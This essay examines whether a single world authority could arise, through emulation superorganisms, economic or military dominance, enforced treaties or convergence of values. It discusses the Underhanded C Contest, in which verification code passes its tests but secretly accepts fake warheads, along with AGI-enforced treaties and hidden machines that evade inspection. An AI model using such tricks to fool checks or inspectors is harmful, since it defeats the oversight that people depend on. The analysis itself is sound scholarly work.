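These emulations' willingness to be deleted would make them more productive. An organisation could save a copy of a worker when she was most rested and focused. For each short task, it could start a fresh copy from that state, have her do the task and then delete her. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. The organisation could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would object to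 this, so organisations made up of them would fall behind.

Copying would also make the members more trustworthy. A ruler today can't be sure what a general or governor will do after years in the job. An organisation of emulations could test one copy exhaustively, make as many more as it needed and replace each one with a fresh copy before its loyalties had time to change. It could staff an entire army, police force and civil service this way. Shulman suggests there could be one such official for every other resident, which would make a large territory much easier to govern.

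He describes two ways this might lead to a singleton. The first is by force. If economies could double in size within weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could quickly outgrow one that banned them, and might then be able to disarm it. Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Retaliation that killed 90% of a country's population would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism that could completely destroy its rival might regard such losses as no worse than its routine deletions, since it could replace the lost members once it had built new hardware. The second way is by agreement, because rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side.

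The argument depends on copies being willing to die for one another. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Agreeing to be deleted many times a day would require much more than accepting that view, but an organisation would need only a few willing people to copy. A bigger weakness is that several countries might have superorganisms at once. Each would be more united, but they would have no more reason to trust one another than states do now, unless their inspections worked.

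### Economic dominance is not rule

A country could produce 99% of the world's output and still be unable to govern those who produce the rest. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't necessarily last or enable the leader to coerce others, and he leaves open whether it would lead to political or military control.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason economic dominance doesn't amount to rule over other countries today, as in the case of North Korea. Before they existed, a state with a hundred times its neighbour's income could usually have raised an army its neighbour could not resist. Against a nuclear-armed neighbour, it would also need a way to destroy or block nearly all of the neighbour's missiles. A very rich country would be more likely to find one, because it would probably be far ahead in technology as well. Economic dominance could then lead to rule, but through a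 military breakthrough that growth alone doesn't guarantee.

The weaker side might also act before it was too late. Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one country from outgrowing them. In the example of the two blocs, the larger one still has only 67% of total output after 50 years, and most of the rise in its share comes after that. If the smaller bloc saw this coming, it would have decades to threaten war, sabotage data centres or demand a share of the technology. A much faster acceleration would leave less time but cause more alarm.

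The leader also might not want to rule. It could become richer by trading with the others than by fighting them, and its citizens might object to conquest. In the example, the smaller bloc's output almost triples by year 99, even as its share falls below 2%, so it could afford more weapons than it had at the start. The world would still be multipolar as long as the larger bloc had no defence against those weapons.

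## Could separate powers agree to form one authority?

Powers that cannot conquer or outgrow one another might still choose to unite, and Bostrom's demand premise gives them a motive.

The motive for forming one authority is clearest in an arms race. Two rivals that each spend 5% of their income on weapons may be no safer than if each spent 1%, but neither can safely cut its spending alone. A race to colonise space would cause similar waste. When several powers own a weapon that could kill millions, everyone's safety depends on the least careful owner. A common authority could set and enforce limits for everyone.

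New technology could make such limits more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. That progress could include new weapons of mass destruction and a rush for resources beyond Earth. But the faster pace would leave less time to negotiate. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

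Bostrom cites the League of Nations and the United Nations as precedents for coordination after a catastrophe, but they only partly support him. The world wars persuaded governments to build new institutions quickly. But even in 1945, after tens of millions of deaths, the victors kept their armies, and five powers could veto any Security Council action against them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

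Bostrom's 2019 paper contains the strongest version of the demand argument. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck. For example, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long, and some of the people who learned it would have destroyed cities.

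The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
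- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. His examples of black balls would need different remedies.

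| Bostrom's example | The danger | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Almost anyone can destroy a city | Near-perfect policing in every country |
| "Safe first strike" | The state that attacks first escapes retaliation | An authority that can restrain states |
| "Worse global warming" | Many small, profitable acts add up to a disaster | An authority that can make every state regulate |
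| "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment destroys the planet by accident | More caution from everyone able to run it |

Bostrom defines the accidental case as one in which even well-coordinated powers would go ahead because they had misjudged the risk. This case does little to support the singleton hypothesis.

For general protection, he thinks the world would need two capacities it now lacks. The first is *preventive policing* so effective that no individual or small group could carry out a highly illegal act, even if they did not fear punishment. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI monitoring the feeds in real time. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

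The second capacity is *global governance* that can reliably solve the most serious problems between states, even when they have strong incentives to break an agreement or refuse to sign one. The two capacities are connected because one state that refused to police its population could leave all the others exposed, so global governance would need the power to make that state comply.

These capacities fall short of a full world government. The governing body would not have to be legitimate or make states cooperate on lesser matters. Bostrom accepts that one superpower could be enough to prevent devastation, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

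Even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the world may not form a singleton. A world that had lost 15% of its people could stay multipolar, rebuild and run the same risk again. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Timing is also a problem, because demand for a common authority is likely to be greatest after a disaster, but protection against a black ball might have to be in place beforehand. States can take decades to agree on a treaty, while the dangerous discovery might spread within days. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that first give warning through a terrible but survivable disaster.

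Nuclear weapons gave such a warning in 1945, yet by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads. Decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament, although Bostrom estimates that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. He grants that governments might have tried harder if the risk had been greater, but points out that a more dangerous technology could also give states stronger reasons to cheat.

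### Why rational powers may fail to agree

Such failures can happen even when leaders are rational, as the political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. Whatever the result, both sides would have been better off if they had agreed to it in advance and avoided the fighting.

Suppose that two states are dividing $100. Either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side, so any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better. More generally, let *p* be the first state's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to the first and second states, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither state likes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever the first state's share is between

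*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Because war always causes losses, there is always a range of bargains that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon therefore asks what could stop rational states from reaching or keeping such a bargain. The same question applies to powers that would all gain from a common authority.

One answer is *private information*. States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. If each side in the example is sure that it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army could fight. Announcing this would not have helped, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

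Powers negotiating a world union would have the same difficulty, since each one's share of votes and taxes would probably depend on how well it could do outside the union.

The other main answer is a *commitment problem*, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep its word. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. To see why this agreement may not be enough, suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 to each country and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. War is then worth 50 to the first country (60 − 10) and 30 to the second (40 − 10), so a 60–40 division would be better for both.

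But land also provides military strength. If holding 60% of the territory raised the first country's chance of winning a later war to 80%, such a war would be worth only 10 to the second country, so the first could demand up to 90. Foreseeing this, the second country would rather fight now, for an expected 30, than accept 40 and soon be left with 10. The first country could promise to stop at 60, but nobody could hold it to the promise. If every division the first country would accept strengthened it this much, the second could not safely agree to any of them.

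Fearon notes that the conditions for this are restrictive. If the countries could trade land in small enough pieces, they could keep adjusting the odds of victory and avoid war. The problem arises only when even the smallest possible transfer changes the odds abruptly. He suggests the Winter War of 1939 as an example. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

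A shift in power can have the same effect without any transfer of land. Suppose that a rising state's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and will be *p*₂ from next year on. In Fearon's model, its rival attacks now if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²,

where *δ* is how much the rival values next year compared with this one, and *c* is what war would cost it, measured in years of control over everything in dispute. If *δ* is 0.9, *c* is 1 and *p*₁ is 50%, the rival attacks if it expects *p*₂ to exceed about 57%. It need not fear an invasion. It fears the terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger.

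*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's account to the race to build superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state succeeds. If an AI lead could widen as quickly as Davidson and Sytsma think possible, the expected shift would be far larger than seven percentage points. Nuclear weapons complicate this conclusion, because the weaker side might lose more in a nuclear war than by conceding everything in dispute. It might then give way without fighting, which would be closer to conquest than to free agreement.

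A common authority could solve the commitment problem once it existed, but it could not enforce the agreement that created it. Joining would itself shift power, because even if states disarmed gradually and handed over their powers one at a time, each would at some point lose the ability to leave by force. The authority would not be secure until then, and afterwards each member would have to trust whoever controlled it. The American states were united for seventy years before they settled whether they had passed that point.

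### Ways to make a promise binding

The proposed remedies are meant to make agreements safe without relying on trust. Better verification would help with private information. The United States, for example, might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without also revealing how to destroy them. Assadi suggests that *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders demonstrate their resolve. But technology might also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it is far too early to be confident about which effect will be stronger.

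Money could make promises more credible. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should place large sums in escrow with a third party, and lose them if they break the treaty. Assadi points out that peace treaties could work the same way. If a country would gain *G* by cheating, and the others would detect it with probability *q*, the deposit has to be larger than *G*/*q* to deter it. With a gain of $10 billion and a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion.

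Deposits held by a third party could help enforce agreements on emissions or fishing quotas. They are much less promising for weapons that could bring world domination, because no deposit would match the gain and the winner might be able to seize the money. The third party also has to be beyond any member's control. Cryptographic escrow might remove the need for a trusted bank, but criminals are its main users today.

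A more speculative idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, robots that would enforce an agreement on their own. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design. The Underhanded C Contest gives a reason to doubt that they could be, since it asks programmers to write C code that looks harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaves.

In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a disarmament scenario in which two states had agreed to let inspectors compare objects with a trusted reference object. To protect military secrets, software would reduce each measurement to a "yes" or "no" answer to whether the object was a nuclear weapon. Contestants had to write software that passed its tests but later returned "yes" for fakes, so that a state could get credit for dismantling them while keeping its real weapons. The winning program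 changed how many bytes of data it analysed, which let an object with very little fissile material pass as a weapon.

The contest is good evidence that reading the code is not enough. It is weaker evidence that a state would get away with the trick, since real inspectors could use several independent instruments and insist on simpler software. Assadi reports that the researcher Lennart Heim suggested the trick might have failed in a language that allows formal verification, which lets programmers prove that code meets its specification. But even a correct proof would not protect a state that had misunderstood what the specification allowed.

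MacAskill's Forethought essay describes treaties that AGI would enforce. Two countries would give an AGI the goal of upholding their treaty and the means to do so. They would also need a verifiable agreement that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot in both countries would obey the treaty. He thinks this would be possible, at least in principle, if researchers learned to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings. He also thinks both sides might want such a treaty to avoid a damaging war or economic conflict.

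If it worked, this would solve the commitment problem, because neither government would command forces willing to break the treaty. But each country would have to understand the machines it could inspect and be sure that the other had no hidden ones. Better methods of reading an AI's goals would help only with the machines that inspectors knew about.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they can't break a promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. Assadi is not convinced, because if such machines resemble today's neural networks, they may find their own workings as hard to read and change as people find their own brains. He accepts that they might redesign themselves to be more transparent.

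In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "unification by treaty" as a way for a singleton to form after several powers have developed advanced AI. A treaty could let the powers avoid wars and arms races, and divide the resources of space without racing to claim them. A power that could achieve nearly everything it wanted with a tenth of those resources would have little reason to gamble its tenth on a chance of winning the rest, though a power that always wanted more might do so. Bostrom accepts that the powers may fail to reach a treaty even if the gains would be large, since each may fear that the others will cheat.

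The best time for such a treaty may be before anyone knows who will lead. While several powers have a real chance of coming first, a guaranteed share insures each of them against losing. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from sharing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power after AGI may be feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates.

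A leading power might still want to share its advantages to avoid an attack. In Fearon's model, a rising state can benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European states sometimes did this with territory, letting rivals make compensating gains. A country ahead in AI could offer others its technology or some of its computing power. That would make the peace safer, but it would also preserve several strong powers.

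### The cost of diversity

Even if powers could make a union binding, they might not want one. Governments provide *public goods*, such as courts and defence, which one person can use without leaving less for others. The cost per person usually falls as more taxpayers share it. But everyone in a country has to live under the same laws, and a larger country usually contains more disagreement about what those laws should be. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) explains that one world government would be the most efficient arrangement if only economies of scale mattered. The main disadvantage of size is that people's preferences differ more.

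A simple version of the trade-off gives each person's total cost as

*K*/*N* + *hN*,

where *N* is the share of the world's population in each country, *K* is the fixed cost of government, and *h* is how quickly the cost of disagreement rises with size. The cost is lowest when *N* is the square root of *K*/*h*. If *K*/*h* is 0.04, the best size is 20% of the world's population, which means five countries. For a single world state to be best, *K*/*h* would have to be at least 1, or 25 times higher.

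The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore developed the best-known model of this trade-off. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), they conclude that democratisation leads to secessions and that closer economic integration increases the number of countries. The second result contradicts the law Reilly found in Wright's book, that government expands until it covers the economy. A small country that can trade freely does not need a large home market, so a worldwide economy reduces the economic disadvantage of being small. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, published by E-International Relations, they add that peace has a similar effect because it reduces the advantage of a large army. They think demand for independence will remain high as long as the world stays democratic, peaceful and open.

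The record since 1945 fits the model, though the end of the colonial empires would have created many new states anyway. Spolaore also describes a second stable pattern, in which countries' large size and low trade with each other reinforce one another. A collapse of world trade might therefore encourage bigger blocs, but it would favour several closed ones rather than a single union.

The model also implies that the world usually has more countries than is efficient, so some mergers would benefit people overall. In theory, those who want a larger country could compensate those who would rather leave. Alesina and Spolaore observe that this is hard in practice, because a government struggles to make credible promises to minorities without alienating the majority. The commitment problem can therefore block a union even when no one is threatening war.

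The diversity of what people want from government is a strong objection to a world state that runs schools, sets an official language and redistributes income. It is a weaker objection to a body that only controls dangerous weapons. People who disagree about religion or taxes may still all want to prevent a man-made plague, and a federation could leave the other questions to its members. Diversity would still matter if protection required constant surveillance, since countries differ greatly in how much they would accept.

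### Cooperation without a central authority

The second main objection is that powers may not need a common authority to solve their problems. The ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only the state could stop people from overusing a shared resource, either by managing it directly or by enforcing private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many cases in which the users managed it themselves. In Alanya, for example, fishers took turns at numbered fishing spots and did their own monitoring. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have also long maintained systems for sharing common land.

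States agreed to limit the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and succeeded without a world government. Traffic also moves across the internet's many separate networks, although no central body can force their operators to cooperate.

These cases are good evidence against the claim that every global problem needs a singleton. But cheating in these cases would bring only a small advantage, which is not true of the hardest problems. A fisher who took someone else's spot would gain a day's catch, and the others could respond the next morning. A state that secretly produced CFCs would make some money but would not come to dominate other states. When the gain is this small, the threat of losing future cooperation can be enough to prevent cheating.

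Fearon compares the harder case to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. How long they expect to be neighbours makes no difference, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Similarly, if a weapon let one power eliminate the others in a single attack, repeated dealings would not protect them.

Independent powers can sometimes escape this problem by making sure they can retaliate. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely credit the relative stability of the later Cold War to forces that could survive a first strike, especially missiles on submarines. The superpowers did not need a common ruler to achieve this stability. How much the world needs a central authority therefore depends heavily on whether future weapons allow retaliation and whether only a few states continue to have them. A weapon that any small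 group could build would defeat deterrence, because some of its users would not care about being punished.

### Would enforced treaties already be a singleton?

States might build strong enforcement against a few dangers and leave everything else as it is. This would not create a singleton if members could still withdraw and rearm.

Suppose instead that all the powers adopted MacAskill's scheme, and that no army or police force would help break the treaty. The arrangement would have security, but it might lack control, since states could still set their own taxes and perhaps fight over borders with other weapons.

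Such an arrangement might be hard to keep narrow. A list of banned weapons would go out of date, so someone would have to decide what else to ban. Inspectors would need access to every country and a budget that no member could cut off. If a border war could destroy the inspection system, the enforcer would also need the power to stop the war and settle the border. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm, which would give it the means to impose its decisions on other matters too.

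Assadi thinks the line between a world government and strong cooperation may be fuzzy, but these additions suggest where it lies. A few enforced treaties become a singleton when some body can extend the rules to new threats, fund itself and settle disputes over territory, and no member can refuse or leave. That body could be a court, a council of states or a machine. The members could try to prevent this by permanently fixing the body's powers at the start, but then it could not respond to a weapon they had not foreseen.

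## Would shared values make many powers act as one?

Powers need enforceable treaties because they want different things. If they all wanted the same thing, they might act together without a treaty or a conqueror. Bostrom thinks a singleton could form this way if "all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures" came to accept the same basic values or goals. Those values and everyone who held them would together be the single agency.

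Assadi gives three arguments that people's unselfish aims may become more alike, but uses them to forecast easier cooperation, not a singleton. The arguments concern what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, so surveys of what people value today can't settle whether the arguments are right.

### Disagreements about facts

Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who both want to benefit the public by handing out political literature. They won't work together, so they miss the savings from printing and distributing on a larger scale. But perhaps they both want people to be safe and prosperous, and disagree only about which policies would achieve that. If so, better social science could bring them together. This argument assumes only that knowledge will grow and that people will respond to it, so it doesn't need a theory of morality.

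In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept part of this. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Advanced AI could help with both problems.

But they think much of today's agreement is shallow. People with very different ultimate aims all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any aim. The agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue their aims more exactly. For example, a life designed to maximize pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which would seem poor to someone who thinks satisfying desires is what matters.

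Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Pressure can evidently change sincere beliefs, but only if someone is strong enough to apply it, so this kind of convergence is closer to conquest than to independent agreement.

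MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk in a partly random direction. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. If each person takes *n* steps on flat ground, each step in a new random direction, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*) steps, which is about 14 after 100 steps and about 1,400 after a million.

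The comparison holds only if nothing draws the walkers to the same place. Even a weak pull would change the result. If each walker also moved 1% closer to a common point before every step, the typical distance between them would never exceed about ten steps. So whether reflection unites people depends on whether such a pull exists, and Assadi proposes one in each of the other two arguments.

### Moral truths that anyone could find

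Values might converge if *moral realism* is true, meaning that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If careful inquiry can discover such facts, future people might come to agree about ethics as they probably will about physics. This is potentially the most powerful argument for convergence, because the same facts would be there for every kind of mind, human or machine, to find.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that people and AI systems might converge on some moral judgements because both could test them against reasons and counterexamples. But it also says that AI might develop peculiar moral frameworks because AI would form its views so differently from people. The argument for convergence depends on moral universalism being true and may hold only until AI far surpasses people in moral ability.

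The main objection is that people can agree about what is right without wanting to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the true morality, if there is one, would probably seem weird or even alien to most people. Philosophers disagree about whether believing something is right necessarily gives a person some motivation to do it. If it doesn't, everyone might accept the true morality and still act as before. If it does, people who like their present aims have a reason to avoid learning what is right. They could tell their AI advisers to take those aims for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook.

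### What people would want on reflection

People's values might converge even if there are no moral facts. A person's *idealised* preferences are the ones they would have after correcting their mistakes, resolving their contradictions and thinking for as long as they needed. Humans have similar bodies, needs and emotions, so their idealised preferences might be nearly the same.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) provides some small-scale evidence. Participants discussed questions such as abortion in a dialogue designed to bring out the values behind their opinions, then considered whether other participants' values were wiser. One began by calling abortion murder and advising people to do what Jesus would want. "Faith-anchored personal growth" won the most support in the religious part of the results. Most participants who started with an ideological answer agreed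 that the winning value was wiser than their own. But two people could both endorse faith-anchored personal growth and still vote for opposite abortion laws.

MacAskill and Moorhouse object that facts and logic leave too many questions open, which they call "free parameters". Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The method of idealising also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give to intuition and how far to move from one's starting point. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can hardly insist that one method is objectively correct. Assadi accepts that different methods or starting points could lead to different results, and he thinks convergence is less likely if there are no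 moral facts.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the idea that rational, unbiased people would agree if they had enough time and information. It calls this idea the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different geometry. The paper then develops an approach to AI safety that doesn't rely on the axiom. This is a good reason not to take convergence for granted, but it is not evidence that convergence won't happen.

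Values could also become more alike without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth may grow. If two groups start with equal wealth, and one group's grows at 4% a year and the other's at 3%, the first will have more than 99% of their combined wealth after 500 years. But patient people can have different aims. They might include rival religions, each saving for its own future.

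MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that widespread convergence is unlikely even in reasonably good conditions, but the convergence they consider is more demanding than a singleton would need. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the *correct* moral view and act on it well enough to bring about a "mostly-great" future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines this as a future at least half as valuable as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. A singleton could form around shared values that are mistaken, and its members could disagree about which experiences are best, provided that none of them would break with the others over it.

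The argument still counts against the popular middle position that humans would converge with one another but not with AI systems. Shared human preferences seem too vague to settle all the free parameters, and an influence strong enough to settle them would probably affect other minds too. Convergence may therefore extend to nearly every kind of mind or hardly happen at all.

### Does conflict stop paying as wealth grows?

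Even if people remain selfish, they may have less reason to fight as they get richer. Assadi cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who points out that prosperity makes a neighbour more worth robbing but also makes each extra dollar less valuable to the robber.

Economists often model the second effect by making *utility*, a measure of how much someone values an outcome, equal to the logarithm of wealth. Suppose that two powers each have wealth *W*, measured in multiples of what they need to survive. One of them considers a war in which the winner takes everything and the loser keeps only 1 unit. If its chance of winning is *p*, war is worth more to it than peace only if

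*p* ln(2*W*) + (1 − *p*) ln 1 > ln *W*.

Since ln 1 is zero, this means

*p* > ln *W* / ln(2*W*).

A power with *linear* utility, which values every unit equally, would fight if *p* were greater than (*W* − 1)/(2*W* − 1).

| Wealth of each power | Chance of winning needed, logarithmic utility | Chance of winning needed, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% |
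| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50% |

If a power has logarithmic utility, doubling its wealth adds about 0.69 to its utility, however rich it already is. But the richer it is, the more utility it loses if it is defeated. A very rich power would therefore turn down a war that it had a 90% chance of winning.

The result depends on the loser falling to a fixed, low level. If losers always kept a tenth of what they had, a power with logarithmic utility would need a 77% chance of winning to choose war, whether it was rich or poor. With linear utility, wealth stops discouraging war once the needed chance reaches about 50%. The result fails if aims are competitive. A power that cares only about its share of the total would gamble its half for the whole at any odds better than even, however rich both sides were.

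Assadi stresses that people's declining interest in extra wealth is a fact about present human psychology, which could change. MacAskill and Moorhouse see nothing incoherent in thinking that 2,000 years of bliss are twice as good as 1,000, or in wanting to own galaxies as collector's items. Growth itself might make such desires more prominent, because abundance satisfies the easy wants and leaves people to fight over the insatiable ones. Suppose someone's utility is 100 ln *x* + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on comfort and *y* is what they spend on monuments to themselves. They will spend their first 100 units on comfort and everything after that on monuments. With 1,000 units, 90% goes on monuments, and with a million, 99.99% does.

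Those remaining wants might be altruistic, since people can care about strangers' welfare long after they have enough for themselves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

The abundance argument has some historical support. Blattman and Miguel report in *Civil War* that low incomes and slow growth are robustly linked to civil war. But this concerns fighting within countries, and poor countries differ from rich ones in other ways, such as how well their governments can keep order. Even if the same is true between countries, the argument is mainly about peace. Rich powers that no longer wanted one another's wealth would have less reason to fight, but also less need for a common authority.

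### Trading instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different values than in complete agreement. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie's promise not to litter, and both will think the world is better. Similarly, two groups could each get nearly everything they wanted if people with ordinary ideas of a good life took the Milky Way and utilitarians who wanted as many happy lives as possible took all the other galaxies within reach.

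This bargain works because one galaxy is enough for the first group. If both groups always wanted more, they would need what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a *hybrid good*, which serves both sets of values at once. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, the other cares only about wisdom, and each owns half of all resources. If each uses its half separately, each gets 50% of the maximum by its own measure. If they can instead create a society that achieves 90% of the maximum for both bliss and wisdom, both are much better off. A hybrid that achieved only 40% on each would be worse for both than separation.

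Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Powers whose values only partly converge could therefore have less room to bargain and still lack a common aim.

Trade also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover handed over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, but they are not sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. Trade can replace shared values, but it still needs enforcement. Trade could also keep the world multipolar, with each group content in its own galaxies.

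### When two rulers want the same city

Even if values converged completely, powers with the same values might still fight. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant mocks this kind of harmony by recalling a pledge King Francis I of France gave to the emperor Charles V. Francis pledged to want whatever his brother Charles wanted, and both wanted Milan. Kant argues that if everyone pursues their own happiness, the result is conflict, even though in one sense they all have the same aim.

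Francis and Charles could not both get what they wanted, because each wanted Milan for himself. If both had wanted only good government for Milan, they might have found an answer that satisfied them both. Philosophers call aims or reasons that refer to the person who has them *agent-relative*, and those that are the same for everyone *agent-neutral*.

Agent-relative aims need not be selfish. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Deontological ethics* gives the example of a morality that requires you to care for your family and me to care for mine. We follow the same rule, but it gives us different aims. The same is true if every government believes it should put its own citizens first.

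In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) argues that people who successfully follow rules like this can all end up further from their aims. Suppose that each of two states can spend its budget either on a project that gives its own citizens a benefit of 10, or on a joint project that gives each country's citizens a benefit of 7. A state that puts its own citizens first will choose 10 over 7, whatever the other state does. If both states do this, each population gets 10 instead of the 14 it would have got if both had chosen the joint project. States that cared equally about everyone would choose the joint project without a treaty, because its total benefit is 14 rather than 10.

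Convergence on the same values can produce a singleton only if the powers want the same outcome. This weakens even the realist argument. If the moral truth is that everyone has special duties to their own family or country, people could all discover it, act on it faithfully and still come into conflict.

### The same aim, but different beliefs

Assadi thinks a group cannot have a collective-action problem in the strict sense if its members all have the same goal, so that whatever benefits one benefits all. But they could still have trouble sharing information or supervising joint work, and he accepts that this might in principle be serious enough to leave the future uncoordinated.

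Powers that share values could even fight because their beliefs differ. Suppose two powers both want to minimise the number of deaths in the world. One has a laboratory where an accident could kill a million people, and the other could destroy the laboratory in an attack that would kill 1,000. The owner puts the chance of an accident at 0.01%, so it expects 100 deaths from keeping the laboratory open. The other power puts the chance at 1%, so it expects 10,000 deaths and concludes that it should attack.

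They should find this easier to resolve than the rivals in Fearon's model would, since neither gains by misleading the other. But each first has to be sure that the other has the same aim. Suppose that disarming would bring a power a gain of 1 if its partner was sincere and a loss of 50 if its partner was pretending. It should then disarm only if it is more than 98% confident that the partner is sincere. Values are harder to inspect than missiles, and an ambitious power would have good reason to pretend to hold popular ones.

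Shared morality may not remove the need for enforcement either. *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (Kavka 1995) disputes US founder James Madison's claim that if men were angels, they would need no government. Kavka's angels may disagree about what moral principles mean or how to apply them to particular cases. They could agree to let an arbitrator decide, but an angel who cared more about the dispute than about keeping agreements might refuse to promise, or later break the promise. Forcing the angels to obey the arbitrator would amount to government. One could reply that truly good people would often accept a decision they thought mistaken, for the sake of peace. That would work for many disputes, but less well when each side believed that millions of lives were at stake.

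Shared values alone therefore do not meet Bostrom's definition. A thousand powers with the same aim would have collective control if they could work out what to do and do it together. They would have security only if they could also notice and stop a member whose values had changed, which requires the same kind of monitoring as a self-enforcing moral code.

However, convergence would remove the largest obstacle to forming a singleton by agreement, which is each power's fear of whoever would control it. If the powers all wanted the same outcome and knew it, they would have much less reason to mind who was in charge. They could set up a common authority to pool information and guard against changes in values without bargaining over vote shares.

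This route requires every major power to converge on the same values. If there were ten powers, and each had an independent 90% chance of adopting them, the chance that all ten would is only about 35%. The chances would not be independent if one discovery persuaded everyone, so this route would be much more promising if there were moral truths that any mind could find. But a single nuclear-armed power that remained unpersuaded could keep the world multipolar.

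## Are the world's values and cultures converging?

The philosophical arguments for convergence concern what people would want after much learning and reflection. Many social scientists have made a more modest prediction, that trade, schooling, rising incomes and shared media will bring people's values together without much reflection. Surveys can test that prediction, and so far they give it little support.

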